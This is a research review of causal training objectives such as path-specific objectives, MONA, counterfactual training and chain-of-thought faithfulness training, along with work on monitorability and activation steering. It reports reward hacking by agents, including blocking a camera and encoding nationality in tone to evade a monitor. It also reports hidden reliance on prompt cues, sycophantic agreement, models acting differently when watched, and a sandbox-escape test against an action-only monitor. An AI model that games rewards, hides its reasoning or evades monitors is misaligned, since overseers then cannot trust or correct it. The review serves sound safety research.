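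Adding this signal to a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised its RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for the paper's version of RRM. Given a long and a short version of the same answer, the ordinary reward model chose the short version 24.6% of the time. The new model chose it 48.0% of the time, so the bias toward length had almost disappeared. In best-of-8 selection, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.31% to 49.94%.

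Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.73% to 88.24%. The best response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which contains less information about the request than compliance does. Lu and colleagues turn the signal off when the preferred answer has a much larger error than the rejected one, but this doesn't fully solve the problem.

Models can hack causal signals when trained against them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, rewarded a model when its answer was sensitive to its written reasoning, and the model's outputs grew towards the maximum length. They stopped this by removing the sensitivity that remained after shuffling the words.

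### Agents that can change what they are rewarded for

A better reward model doesn't solve every problem for an *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions and affects its surroundings. A recommender system can get clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing what they like. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable such as a person's tastes *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say which of its values are good and that deliberate influence on it could easily do harm.

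They start by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, which is a causal graph with extra labels for the agent's decisions and its rewards. For the recommender, the main paths are:

- recommendation → click today
- recommendation → tastes → click tomorrow

An agent can have an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through that variable to a reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by asking whether the agent's choice would matter if it could influence the variable separately from everything else. Here it would, because tastes affect tomorrow's clicks.

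A *path-specific objective* leaves the effect that passes through the delicate variable out of the reward. Let Z be the user's tastes, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. Training uses:

reward( a, with Z as it would have been under ā )

For example, suppose a site shows a user one article a day for two days. The user now clicks on science articles 50% of the time and on gossip 40% of the time. Showing gossip today would raise the chance that the user clicks on gossip tomorrow to 90%, while the default action would leave the user's tastes unchanged.

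| Articles shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with tastes held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Science, then science | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Gossip, then science | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Gossip, then gossip | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours gossip on both days, while the path-specific objective favours science. This objective excludes only the system's own influence on the user's tastes from the reward, so the system can still recommend gossip if the user comes to like it for another reason.

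Farquhar, Carey and Everitt demonstrate the same flexibility in a small simulation where an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point, and a short path blocked by a person would earn 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. When the objective treats the person's position as fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. When the researchers made 10% of the agent's actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the cleared short path. The objective removes the agent's reason to push but gives it no reason to prevent such accidents.

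### What a path-specific objective needs and cannot prevent

The designer has to know the causal graph, decide which variables are delicate, and at least partly measure them. Deciding what an agent may influence is a moral choice. In their recommendation experiments, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but let the system build loyalty by serving users well.

The calculation also needs a counterfactual that nobody can observe. A site can't show someone gossip and then record what that person would have clicked on if the gossip hadn't affected their tastes. With several time steps, experiments generally can't determine this counterfactual, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating the delicate variable's default value by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing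 it at its current value.

In tests with simulated users who came to like whatever topics they saw, all three approaches slowed the change in tastes without much loss of accuracy. Tastes still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues give an example where it might not be stable. If the articles that best fit a person's present views would also radicalise them, a system designed only to match those views will still radicalise the person.

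### Limiting how far ahead training looks

A path-specific objective protects only the variables the designer has marked, and a capable agent may find others. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method that blocks every path through later steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to increase the total of current and future rewards, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, often with less weight on later ones. MONA trains each action only on:

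immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove from the causal diagram that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

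Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward for passing those tests. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so trivial and thorough tests both earn 1 point at the first step. At the second step, the program passes all of the trivial tests, earning another point, but only 60% of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total is 2 points rather than 1.6. MONA uses only the first step's reward to train that step, and this is 1 point for both kinds of test, so the model has no incentive to prefer either.

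### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on a version of this task, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same reward function for both. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and they think this subtly affected learning.

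In another task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone instead. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern.

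Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality was causing its decisions. The MONA agent's performance hardly changed and was about as good as possible without using nationality. The ordinary agent still hid its use of nationality when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, so the monitor didn't cause the hiding.

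The last task was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the task. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push both boxes in and collect two rewards. When the approval was accurate, the MONA agent did what the designers intended, while agents that optimised over enough steps blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Some settings still gave good performance without hacking, but a designer who can't recognise the hack would have trouble finding those settings.

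### Approval and its costs

MONA depends on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Even expert forecasts are risky, because people betting on whether an application will lead to a high reward might notice the hidden signal and bet accordingly, which would lead the overseer to approve the application.

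Relying on the overseer's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have withheld approval. If approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, a MONA agent still does at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better. But it will generally get less measured reward than an agent free to optimise over every step.

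MONA also doesn't address hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output, and a chatbot could flatter its user in a single reply. MONA therefore still needs a good reward model. It also needs each step to be small enough for the overseer to judge. Because MONA reduces performance, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in January 2025 not to use it on the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited. They recommended better monitoring first, and proposed MONA for more capable systems whose hacks people might not detect.

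It is not yet clear how well the method works when the approval has to be learned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the hand-made approval in the camera task with a learned version. The agents did not learn the task well, but they trained for fewer than the roughly one million steps used in the original experiment. With more training, they might learn the intended behaviour or start hacking again.

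## Can a model be trained to say what would change its answer?

Developers can reward a model for its explanations as well as its answers. One useful kind, a *counterfactual explanation*, names a small change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been $4,000 lower. Anyone who can run the model can check this by lowering the debt figure and seeing whether the answer changes.

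A search algorithm usually finds what would change a classifier's answer, whereas a language model can describe its reasons in words. Researchers have tried to improve both kinds of explanation by training the model differently.

### Finding a small change that flips the decision

The search starts from the applicant's data x and looks for a changed version x′ that minimises

(loss for the desired answer at x′) + λ · (distance from x to x′)

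The method gradually adjusts the numbers in x until the classifier's probability for "approve" passes a threshold. The distance, called the *cost*, is the sum of the changes to all the features.

A correct result can still be useless if it combines an income and a debt that no real borrower has together, or requires the applicant to be ten years older. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, call an explanation *plausible* if x′ resembles real examples of the desired class, and *actionable* if it changes only things the person can change.

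Earlier researchers mostly worked on the search. Altmeyer and colleagues object that a carefully restricted search can find sensible changes even for a classifier that also responds to senseless ones, so the explanations make the classifier look better than it is. They train the classifier instead. During training, they repeatedly pick some examples, choose a different class for each at random, search for a counterfactual x′ in that class, and pair it with a real example x⁺ of the class. The loss is:

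total loss = task loss + λ₁ · [ S(x′) − S(x⁺) ] + λ₂ · adversarial loss + λ₃ · [ S(x′)² + S(x⁺)² ]

S is the network's raw score for the chosen class. The λ₁ term lowers the score of the generated example and raises that of the real one. If the search finds an unrealistic borrower whom the network would approve, training makes the network less likely to approve such borrowers, so the next search has to end somewhere more realistic. Once the generated examples resemble the real ones, the two effects cancel out. Training could lower the λ₁ term indefinitely by moving the two scores apart, so the λ₃ term penalises large scores.

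The adversarial loss uses points from early in the same search, before any feature has changed more than slightly. These points are almost identical to the original example, so the network should give them the original label.

To make counterfactuals actionable, training also copies the value of any feature a person can't change, such as age, from x′ to x⁺ before computing the λ₁ term. Suppose the approval score is 0.5·savings + 0.5·age, in standardised units. The generated applicant (x′) has savings of 1 and an age of 2, and the real one (x⁺) has savings of 3 and an age of 3. With λ₁ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.1 times the difference between the real and generated values. Copying the age makes its difference zero, so the savings weight rises to 0.7 and the age weight stays at 0.5.

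| | Weight on savings | Weight on age |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After, with age unprotected | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| After, with age protected | 0.7 | 0.5 |

When age is protected, the network relies relatively more on savings, which the applicant can change. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this only for linear classifiers whose features are independent within each class and follow bell curves.

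### Better explanations from small classifiers

Altmeyer and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on four artificial datasets, four real tabular datasets and the MNIST digits. They compared each network with a conventionally trained one of the same design. The table shows the change in three measures, for which lower is better. Two measure how much the generated examples differ from real ones, by average distance and by the difference between their distributions. The third measures how much an input must change to get a different answer when age (or, for the digits, the top and bottom rows of pixels) has to stay fixed.

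| Data | Distance from real examples | Difference between distributions | Cost with a fixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | −0.2% | −34.4% | −4.0% |
| California housing | −10.7% | −63.1% | −44.2% |
| Credit card default | −10.1% | −50.4% | +18.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7% | −24.8% | −66.0% |
| MNIST | −6.4% | +70.3% | +35.1% |
| Average of all nine datasets | −15.6% | −25.3% | −18.5% |

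The explanations became more plausible on most datasets, but only modestly by the distance measure. The largest improvement, 94%, was on artificial points arranged in circles. The 70.3% increase for MNIST is uninformative because its standard error is 218 points. Without MNIST, the average for that column would be −37%.

The results on the size of the changes needed to alter the network's answer are harder to interpret. On the credit card data, the network's measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to 0, as intended, but the required changes grew. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that plausible changes are often larger and that this outweighed the benefit of protecting age. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the required changes shrank by 66%, although measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. They suggest that the data may violate the proof's assumptions, that other parts of the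 loss may have interfered, or that their measure of sensitivity may not suit this dataset. Smaller required changes therefore aren't good evidence that the network relies less on age.

The figures also cover only searches that succeeded. On the Adult data, the search found an explanation 99% of the time for the ordinary network but only 68% of the time after counterfactual training, even with no feature fixed. On the credit card data, the rate fell from 100% to 72%. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that a longer search would succeed more often and that an explanation requiring very large changes is of little use anyway. Still, a rejected applicant may prefer such an explanation to none.

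Counterfactual training made the networks much more robust to tiny changes designed to fool them. In some cases, these changes reduced the ordinary network's accuracy almost to zero, while the accuracy of the counterfactually trained network fell much less. Accuracy on unaltered data hardly changed except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially. Training with only the λ₁ term or only the adversarial loss also improved plausibility and robustness, but the full loss did so most consistently.

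Even a perfect explanation of this kind describes only how the network would respond to different inputs, which may not match what happens to an applicant who follows the advice. Someone who returns to college to meet an education requirement will also be older, and perhaps more in debt, by the time they reapply. Altmeyer and colleagues set limits on each feature separately and acknowledge that this is a simplification. A changeable feature may also be a proxy for a protected one. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that an organisation could misuse the method by basing its explanations on features, such as education, that are harder for disadvantaged people to change.

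### When written reasoning leaves out the reason

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. People read it to find out why a model gave an answer, and use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. But it can leave out what determined the answer.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives an example with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The question was how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and the options were (A) four times as much and (B) twice as much. A comment next to A labeled it the correct answer and added that language models should not see this. The model answered A and wrote only that A was correct. Without the comment, it answered B, which nobody could have predicted from its reasoning.

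The reasoning therefore didn't help a reader predict the model's answer to a changed input, which means it had poor *counterfactual simulatability*. Hase and Potts turn this measure into a training objective called *counterfactual simulation training* (CST), which uses another language model, the *simulator*, as the reader.

1. Make pairs of inputs. In one version, the original input contains a cue, such as the comment about the Sun or a professor's opinion, and the changed input is the same question without it. In another, a language model writes a related question. For example, a question about which organisms appear first after a forest fire becomes one about which appear last.
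2. Run the model on both inputs and record its answers.
3. Show the simulator the original question, the model's reasoning and answer, and the changed question. If the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer to the changed question, the reasoning counts as good.
4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite any bad reasoning. For cues, the rewrite says directly that the cue influenced the answer. The simulator tests each rewrite, and the copy gets up to ten attempts.
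5. Train the model to produce the good reasoning and avoid the bad, then start again from step 2 with the updated model, for up to six rounds.

With p for the probability the model gives to a piece of reasoning and its answer, the loss for one example is:

loss = −R · log p(good) − λ · R · log( 1 − p(bad) )

A tiny added constant keeps the second logarithm finite. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, so the bad example counts for less than the good one. To test whether the reasoning made a difference, a second simulator sees the model's answer but not its reasoning. The weight R is 5 if the reasoning turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse.

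In the example about the Sun, the second simulator would presumably predict that the model answers A with or without the comment. Reasoning that mentions the comment's influence corrects this prediction, so it gets the higher weight.

Training on the reasoning could also change the model's answers. To keep them stable, Hase and Potts add many of the changed questions to the training data, paired with the model's own responses.

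### How often the reasoning reveals a cue

On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time. A simulator that never predicted a change would therefore be right 65% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts instead use a combined score:

score = √( detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate) )

The detection rate is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and a false alarm is a prediction of influence where there was none. A simulator that never predicts influence scores 0.

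On natural language inference questions from SNLI, training raised the detection rate from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, the combined score rose by 31 to 48 points. By the formula, the SNLI figures imply a gain of at least 57 points, so Hase and Potts may have calculated the two results on different cues or runs. The simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

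The effect also extends beyond the training questions. Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with cues and tested it on other datasets.

| Test questions | Combined score before | Combined score after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, the training dataset | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| ARC, school science | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| ETHICS, everyday moral questions | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA, medical exams | 24.7% | 71.8% |

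Larger models did no better before training but gained more from it. On cues absent from training, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion weights both started at 35%, and training raised the smaller model to 61% and the larger to 70%. Task accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 points. Hase and Potts did not reward correct answers, and they expect that rewarding them would prevent most of this drop.

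### Simpler ways to get the same result

To see whether instructions alone could get a model to report these influences, Hase and Potts asked the largest Qwen3 model to reason exhaustively, to follow a definition of faithful reasoning, or to begin from general principles. They also tried describing the simulation test to it in detail, which worked best but raised the combined score by only about 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. For gpt-oss-120b, they could vary only the amount of reasoning, and more of it didn't help much. The prompt results suggest that the Qwen3 model has some ability to recognise when a cue matters but rarely uses it unprompted.

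Another alternative is pure reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight attempts per question and learns from the ones that pass the simulator's test, with no rewriting. On MMLU, this took over ten hours to reach 78%, which CST reached in two. On new cues, it levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% for CST. It also lengthened the average reasoning from 137 words to 187, while the length stayed about the same with rewriting. Rewriting is faster because the model may almost never mention a cue by itself, so reinforcement learning has few good examples to reward.

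The closest earlier method, *verbalisation fine-tuning*, also rewrites reasoning that fails to mention a cue and trains on the result. In Hase and Potts's comparison, it raised the combined score by 5 points, while CST raised it by 27. CST detected more of the influenced answers and produced fewer false alarms. That fits how the methods differ, since CST checks each explanation against the model's answer without the cue, so claiming an influence that wasn't there also counts as a failure.

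### Questions with no obvious cue

The results were much weaker when a language model wrote the changed questions. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and not always because of better reasoning. On SNLI, the advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4, and on one set of ethical questions it grew from 1.5 to 3. On another set of ethical questions and on legal questions, the simulator that saw only the answers improved as well. The model's answers had become more predictable, and its reasoning helped the simulator little more than before. On MMLU, predictions did not improve.

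One SNLI example illustrates the improvement. The model has to decide whether a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground implies that he is hiking. Before training, it answered no, and its stated reason was that he might be on a street. The simulator therefore expected a yes when the question was changed to place him on a mountain trail, but the model still answered no. After training, its stated reason was that he could simply be standing there, which also applies on a trail, and the simulator predicted the answer correctly.

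A further experiment helps explain the small gains. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the changed one, so the model had to describe a cue's effect in advance. The trained model guessed which cue to discuss. For example, it might explain how it would treat a hidden comment when the changed question contained a professor's opinion, which didn't help the simulator. An explanation can't cover every possible change to a question, so the method works best when the model can predict which change matters.

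Even with cues, the task was fairly easy because Hase and Potts reduced every question to two options. If the reasoning indicates that a cue changed the answer, the simulator can infer that the model would otherwise have chosen the other option. With an open-ended question, the reasoning would also have to include what the model would have answered without the cue.

Hase and Potts found a more surprising failure with cues *against* an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. After training on these cues, the largest Qwen3 model's combined score on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The model learned the training examples perfectly, so the problem was in generalising to new questions. With two options, saying that A is wrong implies that B is right, so a model that had learned a general habit of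 reporting influences should have handled both kinds of cue. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

### Reporting an influence is not resisting it

CST rewards the model for revealing that it followed a cue, not for ignoring it. After training, gpt-oss-120b worked out that doubling the Sun's mass doubles its pull. It wrote that a comment giving the answer as A "seems wrong physically", but still answered A because the comment said so. In another example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it wasn't. The model first argued that it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and agreed with the user.

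This helps anyone who monitors the reasoning, because they can now catch and correct the error, but it doesn't help a person who sees only the final answer. In the example about the Sun, the reasoning even included a statement that the model must not show the comment.

The objective can also make a model more likely to follow cues. Reasoning usually gets the high weight R = 5 when a cue has changed the answer, because the simulator tends to be wrong in those cases without the reasoning. Training on these examples teaches the model to report the cue's influence, but also to give the answer the cue produced, because the examples contain that answer. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, and that higher weights could increase it. A lower weight could sometimes both reduce the influence and improve monitoring. A developer who wants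 a model to resist cues therefore needs a separate objective, such as a reward for correct answers.

### Can training on reasoning teach a model to hide its reasons?

Reading a model's reasoning is useful for safety partly because developers haven't trained that reasoning to look good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it. If training penalises bad thoughts in the written reasoning, the model may stop writing them down but still behave just as badly.

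Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 40 of 100 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning every time. After training that penalises each mention, the model takes 35 shortcuts but mentions only 5. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would report a fall from 40 shortcuts to 5, although the real number has hardly changed.

CST trains on the written reasoning directly, but it may avoid the same risk because it judges the reasoning against the model's behaviour. A model can avoid a penalty for mentioning a shortcut or cue by leaving the mention out, since that penalty depends only on the text. Under CST, if the reasoning leaves out a cue that mattered, the simulator makes the wrong prediction.

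| What the model does | Penalty for mentioning the cue | CST |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue and says so | Penalised | Rewarded |
| Follows the cue and doesn't mention it | Not penalised | Penalised |
| Ignores the cue and doesn't mention it | Not penalised | Rewarded |
| Ignores the cue but claims to have followed it | Penalised | Penalised |

Here, "follows" means that the cue changed the answer. A penalty on the text alone can encourage the behaviour in the second row, but CST discourages it.

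This reply is convincing for influences that the training pairs vary, but it barely addresses other influences. If something influences a model's answers but no pair varies it, training doesn't penalize the model for leaving it out of its reasoning. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on generic questions, which suggests a model won't learn to report every kind of influence from a few examples. They describe their cues as somewhat artificial and say neither kind of changed question represents a specific threat.

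A model trained with CST could also learn phrases that improve the simulator's predictions but mean little to people, much as the model in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment hid nationality in its tone. Rewriting the reasoning in plain language makes this less likely than it would be with pure reinforcement learning, and testing with human readers would help detect it.

### Models that need less written reasoning

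Evidence from late 2026 makes it harder to assume that future models will write out their reasons. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble controlling what their reasoning contained. It described this limitation as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily keep things out of it.

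By December, however, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

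According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including ones that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

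CST checks only whether the text lets a reader predict what the model will do, not whether the written reasoning produced the answer. A developer could therefore apply it even to a model that solves the problem silently and then writes a short account. But the model would have to learn to report on a computation it never wrote down. The cue in Hase and Potts's experiments was visible in the prompt, whereas a factor that arises partway through a long silent calculation may be much harder for the model to report and harder for a developer to vary.

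Training of this kind might also increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both have this effect. CST trains a model on text that a copy of the model has rewritten, and it adds a form of reinforcement learning for generic questions. It could therefore make the model's reasoning more honest by default but also make the model better at omitting something when it has a reason to. Researchers could test this directly by training a model with CST, instructing it to conceal a cue, and comparing it with a copy that had no CST training.

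The counterfactual runs must also represent real use. The institute found, as 凤凰网 also reports, that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. If a model ignores cues during training runs but follows them in real use, CST will reward it for saying that it ignores them.

Monitoring actions alone isn't an adequate substitute. The institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest simulated sandbox, where a monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning, 45% of its escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

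Hase and Potts have shown that training can make reasoning more informative on two-option questions in open models with up to 235 billion weights. The monitoring problem that most concerns the institute involves agents that carry out long tasks, and these experiments don't test whether CST works there. A test would need pairs of tasks that differ in one relevant respect, such as whether a shortcut is available, and a simulator that predicts a whole course of action. It would also need to check that the effect lasts after further training to improve performance, because that training may reward the model for succeeding regardless of its reasoning.

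## Do these objectives make language models easier to control?

Training a model to report its reasons helps people predict it. Control requires something more, which is that a deliberate change inside the model has the intended effect. Suppose a language model keeps a running total while it follows a list of instructions. The total is 7, the next instruction is "add 5", and someone edits the activations to make the total 9. The edit might succeed in three senses:

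- The output changes, so the model no longer answers 12.
- Only the intended behaviour changes. The model answers 14, and its fluency, knowledge and refusals stay as they were.
- The model computes from the edited value. It answers 14 if the next instruction is "add 5" and 18 if it is "double it".

An edit that merely pushed the model towards the word "14" would look correct until the instruction changed.

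### Editing a state the model has written down

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) report the main test of whether a model computes from an edited value. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. In both of their tasks, move A followed by move B gives the same visible part as B followed by A, but the opposite hidden bit.

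For each value of the hidden bit, they averaged the activations at the token where the model writes it. They then added the difference between the two averages, in only 16 of the 3,584 dimensions, to make the activations represent the opposite bit. They left the written text unchanged. The table shows how often the model predicted the next hidden bit that the task's rules give when applied to the edited state.

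| Model and edit | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained to write every state, hidden bit edited | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| The same model, random edit of the same kind | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Qwen trained on final answers only, hidden bit edited | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B trained to write every state, hidden bit edited | 0.93 | 0.94 |

A random edit scores far below 0.5 because the model continues from the original state, whose next bit is always the opposite of the correct one. The model trained on final answers performs at chance.

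The *move-swap control* tests whether the edit simply pushes the model towards one answer. Shih and colleagues kept the edited state the same and changed the next move, using cases where the two moves lead to different hidden bits. The model's prediction matched the actual move 57 percentage points more often than the alternative in the first task, and 68 points more often in the second. In another control, they copied in activations from a different prompt, where the next hidden bit was wrong for the current move. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, so it wasn't copying a stored continuation.

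In these tasks, flipping the current hidden bit also flips the next one, whatever the move, so an edit that just reversed the model's next prediction would pass both controls too. A stricter test would use a task in which the same error has different consequences after different moves.

The edit also worked when the model wrote the whole sequence itself. The edit controlled the next bit in 66% of cases in the first task and 90% in the second, and the final answer in 72% and 85%. These figures cover only attempts with no mistake before the edit, 46% and 77% of the total. Later steps may follow the edit partly because the model reads the altered state it has just written.

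The comparison with final-answer training is weaker in the first task than in the second. In the first task, a probe couldn't read the next hidden bit from the model trained on final answers (its accuracy was 0.515), so that model may never have learned the step, leaving nothing to edit. In the second task, the probe's accuracy was 0.757, and the edit still had no effect.

Shih and colleagues trained on correct intermediate states with ordinary supervision, without a counterfactual loss that required the model to respond correctly to an edit. Their result therefore supports supervising the steps of a computation, but doesn't show whether interchange intervention training would have produced a more reliable state. A natural next experiment would be to compare the two methods on the same task.

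### How ordinary steering vectors compare

Shih and colleagues then tested a common kind of steering vector, the *function vector*. To make one, they averaged the outputs of selected parts of the network over 45 prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added the vector to the activations on prompts with scrambled examples, where "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat", and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer. They defined 100% as the effect of replacing the last token's activations with those from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one.

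| Change at a single layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |

At the strength where it worked, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. It changed the answer without recreating the activations the model normally has at that point. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task and scaled to the same size worked at least as well as the matching one, with an effect of over 60%, while in Llama only the matching vector worked.

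Shih and colleagues chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so these ratios may not be typical. The model might also spread its natural representation of the task over several layers or tokens. Copying one part would then fail even if the model uses the whole representation.

### Fine-tuning with a concept removed

Other researchers intervene on a model's activations during training, usually to stop the model from learning something. A common test case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

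In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept and remove them throughout fine-tuning. For one direction v of length 1, the change is

h → h − (v·h)·v

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The rest of the network never receives the first number, so training can't reduce the loss by changing it and has to fit the data some other way.

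Nadaf (2026) tested the same idea on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf found the directions by comparing the model's activations as it processed identical responses after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the speaker as cautious. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the directions during fine-tuning reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions did not reduce it.

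However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. This matters because anything that stops a model from learning, even a learning rate of zero, will prevent emergent misalignment, as Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters*. They argue for testing methods on training data that combine a trait the developer wants with one the developer doesn't, such as reckless advice about extreme sports written in French. A good method should teach the model to write in French without teaching it to give reckless advice. Over nine such tests, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off on average than adding the unwanted trait during training.

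Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a penalty in place of removal, which fits the usual template for a causal objective. They start with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. They keep a feature only if strengthening it in the original model makes misaligned answers more common and reversing it in a misaligned model makes them rarer. Fine-tuning then uses

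total loss = task loss + λ · Σ (movement beyond the original model's value, in the harmful direction)²

A harmful feature that rises from 2 in the original model to 5 in the fine-tuned one adds 9 to the sum, while one that falls from 2 to 1 adds nothing.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of bad data. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. This result is more selective than Nadaf's, because the model still learned the narrow task, which was itself to give bad advice. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for much longer, the misalignment came back. Their evidence suggests that the model began using features or layers that the penalty didn't cover.

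### Fine-tuning with an unwanted trait added

A stranger method, *preventative steering*, adds the unwanted trait during training. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 along with *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits such as flattery or malice. To get the vector v, a developer averages the activations on responses that show the trait and subtracts the average on responses that show its opposite. During fine-tuning, the activations at one layer become

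h → h + ε·v

where ε sets the strength. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

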